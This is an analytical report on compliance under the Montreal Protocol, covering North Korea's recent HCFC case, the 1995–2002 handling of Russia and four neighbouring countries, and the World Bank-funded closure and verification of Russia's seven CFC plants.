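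But North Korea had missed its own 2023 targets by a wide margin. It had promised to stop producing HCFCs that year but made 24.77 ODP tonnes. It had also failed to explain itself despite repeated requests from the Committee, and the Parties had cautioned it in three earlier decisions. Israel, by contrast, explained that it had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses during a war, and its consumption in 2025 was well below the limit. The Parties appear to have punished North Korea mainly for its long failure to cooperate.

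The suspension may have little practical effect, because no member had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. Yet North Korea reported consuming 51.43 ODP tonnes in 2024 and producing 21.61, which implies net imports of about 30 ODP tonnes, or roughly 540 tonnes if all of it was HCFC-22. Either North Korea's figures are wrong or somebody supplied the chemicals without reporting it, and a ban on legal trade is unlikely to stop such a supplier.

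North Korea rejected the suspension, saying that its plan had depended on foreign assistance that United Nations sanctions had blocked. The Committee therefore could not offer its usual help, and there was little reported trade to cut off. In July 2026 the Committee asked the Secretariat to consider an online workshop for North Korean officials, and to look for an intermediary if the two sides could not establish reliable contact.

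So far, this case supports Victor's view that the list would not change anyone's behaviour. But it is weak evidence about deterrence, because some countries may have complied for fear of losing their supplies, and the Committee's records would not show that.

### How many countries are in non-compliance

The Parties found nine of the Protocol's 198 members in non-compliance in November 2025. North Korea, Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia had exceeded their limits. Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe had not reported their data for 2024.

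By July 2026, only Armenia's 2024 data were still missing, and Zambia's case was over. The Committee had taken up the cases of Israel and Cabo Verde, and the Secretariat was waiting for five countries to explain their 2025 figures.

EIA (2025) gives a higher count. Of the 122 countries with data, 14 had reported HFC consumption above their baselines. Some of these figures may have been errors that the countries later corrected. The count also includes Saint Lucia, whose case the Parties had deferred under a rule for countries with baselines affected by the pandemic.

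Most countries comply, at least according to their own data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all Parties have met their first HFC targets. Reporting has also improved. In 1995, about half of the Parties had not yet reported their 1993 data. By the end of October 2025, 194 of 198 had reported their 2024 data.

The Committee's cases have also changed. UNEP's record of the Committee's main recommendations up to 2000 covers 19 individual Parties, 13 of them from the former Soviet Union and Eastern bloc. Most Parties now over their limits are developing countries, and some consume very little of the controlled substances.

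### Limits of the procedure

The Committee still depends on what governments report. In the period Victor studied, it pursued missing data but did not check whether the figures it received were accurate, although it had the authority to. In 1995, five developing countries had consumption too high for Article 5 status. Kuwait got back under the threshold by blaming a typing error in its halon data, and Lebanon by disputing the population estimate.

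Checks are now somewhat stronger. When Belize asked to lower its baseline in 2026, the Secretariat reconciled the data itself and reached the same figures. The Multilateral Fund is also paying for a check of Armenia's HFC consumption, with results due in 2027. But a review of import records will not reveal a factory that the government has hidden or does not know about.

The Committee could in theory look for such a factory if the country invited it. In July 2026, the Secretariat's representative knew of no case in which the Committee had gathered information inside a country. One member suggested a mission to North Korea, but a UNEP official doubted that it would be possible.

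Atmospheric measurements can show that countries' reports are wrong or incomplete. Measurements of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas formed in making HCFC-22, do not match the emissions that countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Parties responded in November 2026 by requesting more scientific analysis and encouraging countries to share their data voluntarily.

The Committee did not deal with illegal trade in the period Victor studied. The United States was already investigating false import papers for CFCs, and the Committee decided it could do little to help. Its procedure is also poorly suited to smuggling because it relies on national totals, which usually leave out smuggled goods.

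The Committee now checks that countries have licensing systems, and the Secretariat will alert it to any reported HCFC trade with North Korea. But the Committee's July 2026 report contains no smuggling cases. That November, the Parties discussed better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade. They could not agree on a decision, even about additional voluntary tools, and will return to the subject in 2027.

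## How the 1995 cases of Russia and four neighbours were handled

In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland became the first countries to report themselves under the non-compliance procedure, because they expected to miss the phase-out deadline of 1 January 1996. The Implementation Committee's president told the Parties that these cases were the most important the committee had considered so far, according to UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995).

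Russia mattered far more than the other four. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996), a legal study of the case, cites the Protocol's technical advisers, who found that Russia accounted for over 60 per cent of the region's consumption of controlled substances. Russia was also the region's only producer and the main supplier to at least 20 countries. As long as its plants kept running, its neighbours could keep buying, and some of the output would reach smugglers. Werksman also cites a Worldwatch Institute report that illegal imports into the EU from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled what the EU allowed its own factories to make that year.

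### A request for more time becomes a self-report

Russia first warned the Parties in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline, and it wanted up to five more years. In May 1995 the five governments made a joint statement to a working group of the Parties. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian prime minister, followed it with a letter dated 26 May. On 24 May his government had adopted Decree No. 566, which listed its first measures for carrying out the treaty.

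The five governments had planned to take their request straight to the Meeting of the Parties, which Victor considers a more political forum. But in August the Committee took up the statement and the letter and treated them as a self-report. Russia had never described them that way, and Werksman calls the step bold. Still, Russia did not object, and its delegates attended the Committee's meetings on the case.

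The Committee divided the joint statement into five separate cases. It kept the existing deadline and required each country to explain how it would get back within its limits. If the Meeting of the Parties had handled the statement instead, governments would have negotiated over moving the deadline for the countries as a group.

The Committee began with Russia on 25 August 1995, because Russia was a major producer and the only one of the five countries that had not reported its data. Russia and Bulgaria both had seats on the Committee at the time, but neither could help write the recommendation on its own case.

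The Russian delegate said that the figures were scattered among several agencies. Imports and exports could only be estimated, because there had been no strict border controls within the former Soviet Union until that year. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Committee accepted Decree 566 as a first step but wanted production and consumption figures, a list of recycling plants and a schedule for compliance. The Committee also raised the possibility of restricting trade between Russia and other industrialised countries.

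Russia submitted a phase-out programme in October and revised it in November. It also supplied its missing baseline data, which the Committee required before approving any plan.

### Why Russia had complied until then

Russia reported figures for 1995 that were within its limits. Its government admitted that this was due to economic collapse and not to any policy. The World Bank later reported that Russian production of ozone-depleting substances fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, while consumption fell from 70,000 tonnes to under 10,000.

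A recession can cut CFC output sharply, but not to zero while people still own refrigerators that need refills. In January 1996 Russia's CFC limits fell from a quarter of 1986 levels to zero, and it had no factories making the main substitutes. According to Werksman, Russia had to choose between restraining its industry, importing expensive substitutes and breaking the treaty.

The technical advisers considered doing nothing and letting the recession end CFC use. They noted that this might even speed up the phase-out by bankrupting the firms that depended on CFCs. But thousands of people would have lost their jobs, and the Parties had supported other countries in difficulty.

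Some observers doubted that Russia had complied at all. Victor reports claims that it was already breaking the ban on halons and supplying smugglers, and says that many people privately distrusted its data. Nobody could check the data independently.

### Russia's legal arguments

Russia asked for extra time, financial and technical aid, and no new limits on its exports. It supported these requests with several legal arguments, which Werksman examines.

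The Russian environment minister pointed out that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol. But Russia had ratified the London Amendment in January 1992, within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution. As a party to that amendment, it was automatically bound by the decision later that year to bring the phase-out forward to 1996. Russia had also inherited the factories that made 110,000 of the Soviet Union's 125,000 tonnes in 1990. The break-up did cause a problem with data, because the old trade figures were for a country whose borders no longer existed.

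The minister also called the Soviet collapse "beyond doubt a case of force majeure". Under the law of treaties, a state can sometimes suspend its obligations if events have made them impossible to perform, or if circumstances have changed fundamentally since it accepted them. Werksman considers legal opinion too divided to say whether either rule would have excused Russia. Neither Russia nor the Committee discussed the argument in detail, and he concludes that Russia raised it mainly to win sympathy and make the other Parties uneasy. The argument also fitted the facts badly, because the collapse had helped Russia stay within its limits, and closing the CFC plants was expensive and disruptive but not impossible.

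Russia had a better case when it complained of unequal treatment. It had the early deadline and was supposed to pay into the Multilateral Fund, while Brazil could draw on the Fund even though its income per person was, by some calculations, higher. Russia was more than $54 million behind with its contributions and said it was now poorer than many of the countries it had to help. It wanted the Protocol to recognise a special status for economies in transition, as the 1992 climate treaty did.

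Werksman finds this complaint partly justified. He also notes that Russia was lobbying at the time to join the OECD, the club of richer industrial countries. Russia never proposed an amendment to create the new status, and the other Parties largely ignored the idea. Copying the climate treaty would not have brought Russia aid, because that treaty excused economies in transition from financial contributions but did not let them draw on its funding.

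The Committee responded to the request for extra time by saying that the Protocol had no provision for giving a single country an extension, and it left the matter to the Meeting of the Parties. The Meeting granted no extension but accepted that Russia's phase-out would be gradual and continue well beyond 1996. This let Russia take longer without creating a precedent for other countries that wanted a later deadline.

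### Different terms for the five countries

The Parties met in Vienna from 5 to 7 December 1995 and adopted a separate decision for each country. The delays in the table are the technical advisers' estimates from August.

| Country | Expected delay | New limit on exports | Aid conditional on settling questions with the Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | About 2 years | None | No |
| Bulgaria | About 2 years | None | No |
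| Belarus | About 4 years | Yes, by agreement | Yes |
| Ukraine | About 4 years | Yes, by agreement | Yes |
| Russia | About 4 years | Yes, but disputed | Yes |

Poland and Bulgaria received easier terms because they were closer to compliance and, like other central European countries, depended less on Russian supplies. In UNEP's *Decision VII/15*, the Parties accepted Poland's assurance that it would probably comply in 1996, despite some doubt that it could get enough substitutes. Poland was to inform the Secretariat if its prospects worsened. Bulgaria made no controlled substances and was already taking the necessary measures. The Parties only noted in UNEP's *Decision VII/16* that it might miss its limits in 1996, in which case the Committee would return to the matter.

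Belarus and Ukraine could have passed Russian controlled substances on to other countries, but they neither made nor recycled any themselves, so a promise not to export was easy to make. Under UNEP's *Decision VII/17* and *Decision VII/19*, they agreed not to export to industrialised Parties outside the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics, and those Parties were not to import from them.

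If the Committee had questions about the countries' reports or actions, aid payments were to wait until the countries had settled them with the Committee. The money would come from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which had agreed to follow the Committee's advice.

According to the World Bank, the GEF also paid for ozone projects only in countries that had ratified the London Amendment. Belarus ratified it in July 1996 and Ukraine in February 1997, and the prospect of funding probably encouraged them. But the GEF cannot have applied the rule strictly, because by 1995 it had approved a project in Bulgaria, which did not join the amendment until 1999.

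### The dispute over Russian exports

By late November, Russia and the Committee had agreed on most of a draft decision, but not on the paragraphs about monitoring and trade. Under the draft, Russia could sell controlled substances to industrialised countries only if they belonged to the CIS. The Committee's president argued that the profits from exports were slowing the phase-out and putting financial assistance at risk. Donors would presumably have been reluctant to pay for closing factories that were earning hard currency from exports.

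The Committee did not want to stop Russian sales within the CIS. The technical advisers had warned that a complete ban would push buyers towards the black market. Idle plants in countries outside the Protocol, such as Tajikistan, might also have restarted to replace the Russian supply.

Russia wanted to continue its lawful sales to developing countries and planned to recover and recycle old chemicals for export. Werksman and Victor both report that some developing countries tried to extend the restrictions to Russia's sales in the developing world. Werksman describes these countries as Russia's competitors in that market.

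On the last day of the meeting, the Philippines proposed changes to the draft on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. Malaysia's delegate said the aim was to stop other countries from re-exporting Russian chemicals. He did not mention competition, though a seller would have had a commercial reason to support the changes. The United States also supported them. American investigators were then pursuing smugglers of Russian CFCs, so concern about re-exports was reasonable whatever other motives there were.

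### Adoption over Russia's objection

Russia's delegate called the trade and monitoring paragraphs discriminatory and asked for a vote on replacing one and deleting the other. He argued that the Protocol's list of responses began with assistance, then cautions, and ended with the suspension of rights, but that the Parties were going straight to the harshest measure against a country that had met its obligations for five years. He said that if they did so, Russia would reconsider how it carried out the Protocol.

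But the Parties had never agreed to use the list's items in order. Werksman suggests other objections Russia could have raised. The Parties had not yet found Russia in non-compliance, since the deadline was still three weeks away. The restriction seemed to cover substances added by the Copenhagen Amendment, which Russia had not ratified, and it made Russia responsible for what traders did in other countries.

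Brazil then asked how the meeting should proceed. The Secretariat explained that when only one Party objected to a decision, the practice was to adopt it by consensus and record the objection in the report. The Parties did so without holding the vote that Russia had requested.

Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and considers it more important for the Protocol's future than the content of the decision. If a country could veto measures against itself, a procedure that singles out offenders could hardly work. He found only one earlier case in which the Parties had overridden an objection, when Japan reserved its position on the technical matter of giving the Multilateral Fund legal personality.

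The practice the Secretariat described covered only a single objector. Four other governments had supported Russia's request at the start of the year, but by the closing session they were covered by separate decisions. The Parties had adopted those on Belarus and Ukraine the day before. If either country had joined Russia in objecting, the Secretariat's answer would not have settled the matter. By handling the countries separately, the Committee made it easier to isolate Russia.

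The Parties did not otherwise exclude the countries. At the same meeting they elected Ukraine to the Implementation Committee and, despite Russia's arrears, gave it a seat for the coming year on the committee that ran the Multilateral Fund.

### Whether the decision banned any exports

In UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, the Parties noted that Russia had complied in 1995 but would probably not comply in 1996. They set no new deadline. By the end of January 1996, Russia was to send more details on its political commitment to the phase-out and on how it would enforce its trade rules.

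The paragraph on trade "allows" Russia to export to industrialised members of the CIS, including Belarus and Ukraine. In return, Russia had to ensure that nobody re-exported the chemicals from the CIS to any Party. The decision does not explicitly forbid Russia to export to anyone else.

It can therefore be read in three ways:

- **No ban.** Permission to sell to some countries does not by itself prohibit sales to others.
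- **A ban on sales to industrialised countries outside the CIS.** The permission would have been pointless if Russia could already sell to every industrialised Party.
- **A ban on all sales outside the CIS.** This would have given Russia's competitors what they wanted.

The middle reading fits the text best. The paragraph on aid requires Russia to report its trade with developing countries, so that the Parties can check whether its production for those countries exceeds the basic domestic needs allowance. That requirement would make little sense if all such trade were illegal. The decisions on Belarus and Ukraine also show that the Parties could write an explicit ban when the country agreed to it.

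Russia and the other Parties soon acted on this reading. According to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, Russia began controlling its exports in July 1996 and sold only to developing countries and CIS members, "as per decision VII/18". Some other countries had still imported small quantities from Russia that year.

Victor doubted that Russian export controls would be strict enough to matter. He thought the decision might have more effect by giving other governments a justification for refusing Russian shipments. A western European customs service could then block a shipment without relying on Russia to police its own traders.

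If the decision did restrict trade, its legal basis must have been item C of the Protocol's list. The Parties would then have used that item 30 years before the North Korean case.

No trade court tested the restriction. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) might have challenged it as a breach of free-trade rules, but Russia had not yet joined. Victor calls this a blessing for everyone who wanted Russia to comply, because it was unclear whether WTO rules permitted such measures. Werksman expected Russia's complaints that the restriction was illegitimate, disproportionate and unnecessary to come up again in a later dispute between trade and environmental law. The Russian case therefore provides little evidence about whether such a restriction would survive a challenge from a WTO member.

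### Russia under review, 1996–1998

Despite its protest in Vienna, Russia kept cooperating. It could have withdrawn from the Protocol after a period of notice, but it would then have lost its lawful sales to developing countries and faced restrictions on products containing CFCs. It also needed the goodwill of the industrialised countries. In February 1996 its environment minister wrote to the Secretariat to reaffirm Russia's commitment and report new export restrictions. In March the Committee advised the GEF to look favourably on the Russian projects then awaiting approval, but it wanted more information before supporting others.

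The Parties formally found Russia in non-compliance later that year, in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*. They also noted "considerable progress" and kept its aid conditional on settling any problems with the Committee. Russia had to meet as much of its own need as it could with recycled CFCs and make correspondingly fewer new ones. By February 1997, it was to report the supplier, recipient and type of every ozone-depleting substance it had traded in 1996. This was much more detail than the Protocol required of other countries.

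Russia supplied the information, and some of its trading partners helped clarify it. In 1997 the Parties recommended that the GEF and other donors continue to consider Russian projects favourably.

UNEP's *Decision X/26* (1998) reports that Russia's CFC consumption fell from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, the first year after the deadline, a drop of 41 per cent. Russia produced 16,770 ODP tonnes of the five main CFCs in 1996, against a target of 28,000 in its own programme. Meeting that target is weak evidence of effort, because it was two-thirds higher than actual output.

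Russia's production exceeded its consumption by about 4,400 ODP tonnes in 1996. If both figures cover the same CFCs, roughly a quarter of its output left the country that year. The export restriction limited which countries could buy Russian CFCs but had not ended the industry's foreign sales.

In the 1998 decision, the Parties recorded Russia's promise to end production and consumption by 1 June 2000. They attached terms that have since become standard. Russia would have good standing and receive further aid as long as it kept to its schedule, and the Parties formally cautioned that it could face measures under item C if it did not. The threat to cut off its supply of CFCs and halons meant little because Russia made its own. Losing the aid or its remaining export markets would have hurt Russia more.

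### How the other cases ended

By the end of 1999, Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Bulgaria had either returned to compliance or given the Parties a date:

| Country | Delay expected in 1995 | Date of phase-out or return to compliance | Time after the 1996 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | About 2 years | 1 January 1998, achieved | 2 years |
| Belarus | About 4 years | 1 January 2000, promised | 4 years |
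| Russia | About 4 years | 1 June 2000, promised | 4 years 5 months |
| Ukraine | About 4 years | 1 January 2002, promised | 6 years |

Bulgaria's case was the simplest. It did not comply in 1997 because it consumed 1.6 ODP tonnes of halons, but with help from the GEF it was back within its limits by 1 January 1998. In UNEP's *Decision XI/24*, the Parties thanked Bulgaria for its work and gave it the same caution as Russia.

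Belarus consumed 599.7 ODP tonnes in 1996. UNEP's *Decision X/21* records that Belarus had a list of foreign-funded projects but did not send the plan with yearly targets that the Committee had requested. At a hearing on 16 November 1998, its delegates told the Committee that their government had adopted a phase-out by 1 January 2000. The cabinet had approved it only three days earlier, evidently to be ready for the hearing. Belarus warned that agricultural refrigeration might cause difficulty.

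Ukraine worried the Parties more because its consumption had nearly doubled, from 767 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 1,470 in 1996. Some of this increase may have come from better records, since the Parties praised Ukraine for working with customs and industry to improve its data. Ukraine wanted to import CFCs for existing refrigeration equipment until 2010, the phase-out deadline for developing countries. The Parties rejected that request in UNEP's *Decision X/27* and recorded Ukraine's promise to complete its phase-out by 1 January 2002. They urged Ukraine to recover old refrigerant and plan for its repair needs, because its Russian suppliers' plants were due to close in 2000.

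The 1998 decisions on Belarus and Ukraine show what their governments promised, but not whether they kept those promises. Closing the Russian plants would make the promises easier to keep by removing the main source of supply. Ukraine later came before the Parties again, this time over HCFCs. UNEP records a plan meant to bring it back into compliance with the HCFC limits in 2015.

### Russia reaches zero

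Russia missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000. According to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, it was by then following a new list of urgent measures dated 30 December 1999. Its data for 2001 showed no production or consumption of the substances in Annexes A and B. The Parties confirmed this in UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* in 2002 and commended Russia's efforts.

Russia had asked for up to five years beyond January 1996, and 2001 was its first full year at zero, so in practice it took the extra time that the Parties had refused to grant. But it spent those years under annual review, with restricted exports and aid that the Committee could delay. A formal extension would have made its production lawful and removed much of the reason for these conditions.

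The procedure was responsible for only a limited part of the overall decline in Russian production of ozone-depleting substances. By the World Bank's figures, production had already fallen by 90 per cent between 1990 and 1998, mostly because of the recession. The remaining 12,070 tonnes came from factories that had survived the recession and still had customers. In October 1998 Russia signed an agreement with foreign donors to close these factories.

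## How Russia's CFC plants were paid to close

The World Bank ran two programmes to end the production and use of CFCs in Russia. One gave grants to factories that used CFCs so they could switch to other chemicals. The other, the Special Initiative, paid seven enterprises to close their CFC and halon production for good. The Bank added the second programme because users had little reason to switch while Russian plants kept selling them cheap CFCs.

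### Grants for factories that used CFCs

In 1996 the GEF approved up to $60 million for Russia, in three tranches. Before each new tranche, the World Bank reported on its progress and submitted another list of projects (World Bank, *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project*, 1999). Each enterprise had to show that its business was likely to survive. Some of the larger factories paid a substantial part of the cost, but the refrigeration repair companies each paid less than a tenth.

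The first grant went to Arnest, which made spray cans in the North Caucasus and was one of Russia's largest users of CFCs. The GEF contributed $5.65 million towards new filling lines that used hydrocarbon propellants. Arnest stopped using CFCs by mid-1998, and in January 1999 Russian officials confirmed that it had destroyed the critical old equipment.

Many other users were close to bankruptcy. The first tranche was also supposed to convert Birusa, Russia's largest refrigerator maker, but the company had almost stopped production in 1996. The Bank postponed the grant and later rejected the project. It cut a project at Sibiar, a spray-can maker in Novosibirsk, by about a third because the company could not afford its share of the original plan.

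The Bank and its Russian partners screened more than 80 enterprises, and the GEF eventually financed 36 projects for CFC users. *GEF EO Terminal Evaluation Review Form for OPS4*, by Ranja, a reviewer for the GEF's evaluation office, lists two of them as unsatisfactory and one as marginally satisfactory. One of the unsatisfactory projects was at Altaivitaminy, a maker of medical sprays, which installed the new equipment but kept using CFCs. The Bank wanted at least part of the grant back.

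### Why grants to users were not enough

Cheap CFCs weakened the incentive to convert, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). Producers were short of money and would keep supplying CFCs as long as they had buyers, including in neighbouring countries where the GEF was paying for similar conversions.

The refrigerator maker Stinol, for example, had already adapted its factory to use substitutes but kept buying CFC-11 and CFC-12 because they cost less. In 1998 it used 286 tonnes, well over half of the total used by Russian refrigerator manufacturers. It planned to switch only when the CFC plants closed. A new grant could hardly have helped, since Stinol already had the equipment.

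Low prices also attracted new users. A dry-cleaning business called Diana used 14 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1997 and 80 tonnes in 1998. The Bank would not pay it to convert because that would have rewarded a company for adopting CFCs during the phase-out.

Some conversions made commercial sense even with cheap CFCs. The spray-can maker Arnest expected to save $1.9 million in operating costs by using hydrocarbons, and another, Chiton, had switched without a grant. But the refrigerator maker Iceberg expected its operating costs to rise by about $490,000. A grant for equipment didn't remove the higher running costs for companies like Iceberg. Closing the CFC plants would remove the cheaper option for everyone.

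### Seven enterprises at a ninth of their capacity

By 1997 the seven enterprises were using about 11 per cent of their production capacity. The table gives their capacity, quotas and output in tonnes, not weighted by ozone-depleting potential (ODP).

| Enterprise | Product | Capacity | 1997 quota | 1997 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimprom, Volgograd | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 24,000 | 5,000 | 7,023 |
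| Chimprom, Volgograd | CFC-113 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 243 |
| Halogen, Perm | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 30,000 | 7,000 | 2,945 |
| Halogen, Perm | Halon 2402 | 300 | 300 | 162 |
| Kaustik, Volgograd | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 30,000 | 4,000 | 4,300 |
| Altaichimprom, Slavgorod | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 384 |
| Kirovo-Chepetsk | CFC-113 | 5,800 | 1,000 | 415 |
| Kirovo-Chepetsk | Halon 2402 | 1,030 | 0 | 0 |
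| Redkino | CFC-13 | 200 | 90 | 75 |
| Applied Chemistry, St Petersburg | CFC-115 and two halons | 130 | 82 | 0 |
| Total | | 139,460 | 19,472 | 15,547 |

Russia's environmental regulator, the State Committee for Environmental Protection, had set a quota for each plant since 1996. In 1997 Chimprom exceeded its quota for CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 40 per cent, and Kaustik exceeded its own by 7.5 per cent. The regulator approved both overruns and let the two plants draw on a reserve of 14,176 tonnes that it kept for exports and urgent domestic needs. Halogen and Altaichimprom made much less than they were allowed, so the four plants produced 14,652 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 against a combined quota of 17,000.

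In 1998, however, the four plants exceeded their combined quota by a fifth. They made 11,914 tonnes against 9,900, and Chimprom alone made nearly twice its share. Exports, which came out of the reserve, explain only about half of the excess. The reserve had by then grown to 15,920 tonnes, more than the whole industry produced that year. With so much in reserve, the regulator could approve almost anything the plants were likely to sell, so the quotas probably did little to hold down national output. (The Bank's summary puts Russian output in 1998 at 12,070 tonnes, but that is the sum of the quotas. The enterprises reported 12,464.)

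Russia exported 3,954 tonnes in 1997, about a quarter of its output:

| Destination | Share | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| CIS countries, mainly Ukraine and Belarus | 42% | 1,660 |
| Developing countries, directly | 13% | about 510 |
| OECD countries, as cargo in transit to developing countries | 45% | about 1,780 |

The importing countries supplied documents to show that the transit cargo would continue to developing countries. Smugglers in Miami had used false papers for this kind of trade, so such documents were weak evidence of where the CFCs ended up.

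### The contract

In 1996 the World Bank began looking for money to close the plants. By July 1998 all seven enterprises had agreed in principle. That October, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, ten donor countries met in Moscow and pledged $19 million. The United States promised $6 million of this and Britain $3.4 million. With about $8 million from the GEF, the total came to $27 million, of which $24.7 million was for the enterprises. The rest would pay for administration, technical help and inspections.

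The participants also settled the main terms in Moscow:

- All seven enterprises had to sign grant agreements before any of them received money. The Russian government also had to enact a ban on production.
- Each enterprise would receive 30 per cent of its grant after all seven had signed. This came to about $7.4 million in total.
- The remaining 70 per cent, about $17.3 million, would follow only after inspectors had confirmed that every plant had closed permanently.
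- An enterprise that failed to close, or later restarted production, would have to repay its grant. The Russian state would have to repay the money if production continued or resumed anywhere in the country.
- Inspectors would have access to the sites, including for unannounced visits, subject to rules on commercial secrets and conflicts of interest.
- Monitoring would continue for five years after closure.

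Payment depended on all seven enterprises closing because the large ones had spare capacity. Halogen, Kaustik and Altaichimprom could each have made all of Russia's 1997 output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 with less than half of its capacity. If the donors had closed only two of these three, the third could have taken over their customers.

This condition also meant that any one enterprise could delay payment to the others. Applied Chemistry, with a capacity of only 130 tonnes, could have blocked the $17.3 million by refusing to close. The production ban reduced that risk by giving the government authority to force a plant to close. The state's duty to repay gave it a reason to use that authority and to watch for producers outside the seven enterprises.

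An earlier draft had divided the money into three payments of 25, 65 and 10 per cent. Under the final terms, the donors had nothing left to withhold after the second payment, so during the years of monitoring they would have to rely on recovering money they had already paid.

The Protocol's basic domestic needs allowance would have let Russia continue making some CFCs for developing countries, but Russia agreed to give up that right when the plants closed.

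### How inspectors verified closure

According to the closure-plan annexes in the Bank's 1999 document, consultants and each enterprise first had to record the production process, the main equipment with its dimensions and any serial numbers, the spare parts, the suppliers of raw materials, and the output for every year since 1990. Inspectors could later use this record to tell whether a reactor had disappeared or a pipe had been reconnected.

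The enterprise next had to explain how it would make production impossible. It could destroy, dismantle or store the equipment, move it to another site, use it for a different product, or disable it and leave it in place. This flexibility made closure cheaper, but stored or disabled equipment is easier to bring back into use than scrap. A group of independent experts, three of them chosen by the donors, reviewed each plan before the Bank approved it.

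When managers announced that a plant had closed, inspectors would check the physical evidence against the plan. They would examine the blind flanges (solid plates bolted across pipes to block them), visit the places where the enterprise had disposed of equipment, and check reused equipment in its new location.

Storage tanks needed a separate check. Inspectors could take samples or measure the pressure of the vapour above the liquid, which differs from one chemical to another at a given temperature. Either method could detect CFC-12 in a tank labelled as a permitted refrigerant.

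Factories make CFC-11 and CFC-12 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, so inspectors would also look for these raw materials in tank cars and delivery records. They could compare quantities too, because making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, and a tonne of CFC-12 at least 1.27.

Russia's figures for 1997 show the value and limits of this method. The regulator recorded 14,286 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Making that much would have taken at least 16,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, but Russia reported using only 14,798 tonnes as feedstock. The plants may have drawn on old stocks, or the records may have been incomplete. Inspectors would have to resolve such a gap before using the accounts as evidence of closure.

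They would also interview employees in production, purchasing, shipping and accounts, and compare their answers with the documents. Hiding a working plant would require people in several departments to keep the same secret.

Preparations at individual plants began in 1999. An environmental assessment of Halogen's closure plan, prepared for the World Bank, used information that the Bank's mission gathered that July from the company and the American consultancy Arthur D. Little.

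The Bank had expected the plants to close by July 2000, but they stopped production at the end of that year and finished closing in June 2001. The Bank formally verified the closures in July 2002. The enterprises received their final payments only after their closure was confirmed, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. All seven were still closed during a monitoring mission in June 2003 and further visits in July 2004.

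### Output doubled before it stopped

Russian production rose sharply in the two years before it ended. The 2004 completion report gives these figures:

| Year | Output, ODP tonnes | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 14,196 | |
| 1999 | 18,778 | +32% |
| 2000 | 28,975 | +54% |
| 2001 | 0 | −100% |

The 1998 figure is higher than the 12,464 tonnes the enterprises reported, partly because it is weighted by ODP, and a tonne of halon 2402 counts as 6 ODP tonnes. The rest of the difference probably comes from later corrections, since the enterprises' figures were unofficial.

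Stockpiling explains most or all of the increase in 1999, although the Bank does not identify the cause. People would still need CFCs to repair refrigerators after the plants closed, so the regulator gave producers an extra quota for building up reserves. The ordinary quotas for 1999 came to 6,998 tonnes and the extra ones to 10,430. Together they equal about 17,900 ODP tonnes, and actual output was only 5 per cent higher.

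The increase in 2000 is harder to explain. The plants made about 47,800 ODP tonnes in 1999 and 2000 combined, roughly 37,000 tonnes more than official forecasts of Russian consumption for those years (about 10,600 tonnes). A five-year reserve would account for 15,000 to 20,000 tonnes of the surplus, because Russian planners expected to need 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year after closure. In 2004 the Bank expected the remaining stocks to last until the end of 2005, which fits a reserve planned for five years. On these figures, the other 17,000 to 22,000 tonnes went to exports, to higher domestic use than forecast, or into larger reserves than Russia needed.

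The plants had several reasons to produce as much as they could. This was their last chance to sell new CFCs. The rouble had also fallen from about 6 to the dollar at the end of 1997 to more than 20 a year later, which made Russian CFCs cheaper abroad and imported substitutes more expensive at home. The Special Initiative may also have encouraged production, since the regulator proposed to divide the money partly according to current output. It is unclear whether any plant increased production for that reason.

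A delay in the ban gave the plants more time. A government resolution of May 1999 banned production for ordinary uses from 1 July 2000, but edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* dates the ban to 20 December. The plants had so much idle equipment that they could use the extra months without building anything.

The surge reduced the environmental benefit of closing the plants. In 1999 and 2000, they made about 19,400 ODP tonnes above the 1998 level. Had they stayed open, they might have made between 3,600 and 8,000 tonnes a year, based on forecasts of domestic demand plus the exports of 1997 and 1998. At that rate, they would have taken roughly two and a half to five and a half years to make the extra 19,400 tonnes. On this estimate, closure began to reduce total production only some time between 2003 and 2006.

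### What the donors paid per kilogram

The Special Initiative cost $26.2 million in the end. The price per kilogram depends heavily on which measure of production we use:

| Measure of production | Tonnes | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Annual capacity | 140,000 | $0.19 |
| Output in 1995 | 40,050 | $0.65 |
| Output in 1997 | 15,547 | $1.69 |
| Output in 1998, ODP-weighted | 14,196 | $1.85 |
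| Output in 2000, ODP-weighted | 28,975 | $0.90 |

The GEF promoted the closure as remarkably cost-effective at $0.20 per kilogram of capacity, but most of that capacity was idle and unlikely to find customers. The Bank's 2004 figure of $0.90 is low because output had doubled just before closure. The 1998 figure better measures what the donors bought because it predates the Moscow agreement and most of the stockpiling.

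One Chinese trader quoted a price of $2 a kilogram in 1997. At that price, Russia's output that year would have sold for about $31 million, so the $24.7 million set aside for the enterprises equaled less than ten months of sales, and they had to give up production permanently. If Russian producers charged less than that, the payment would have covered a longer period.

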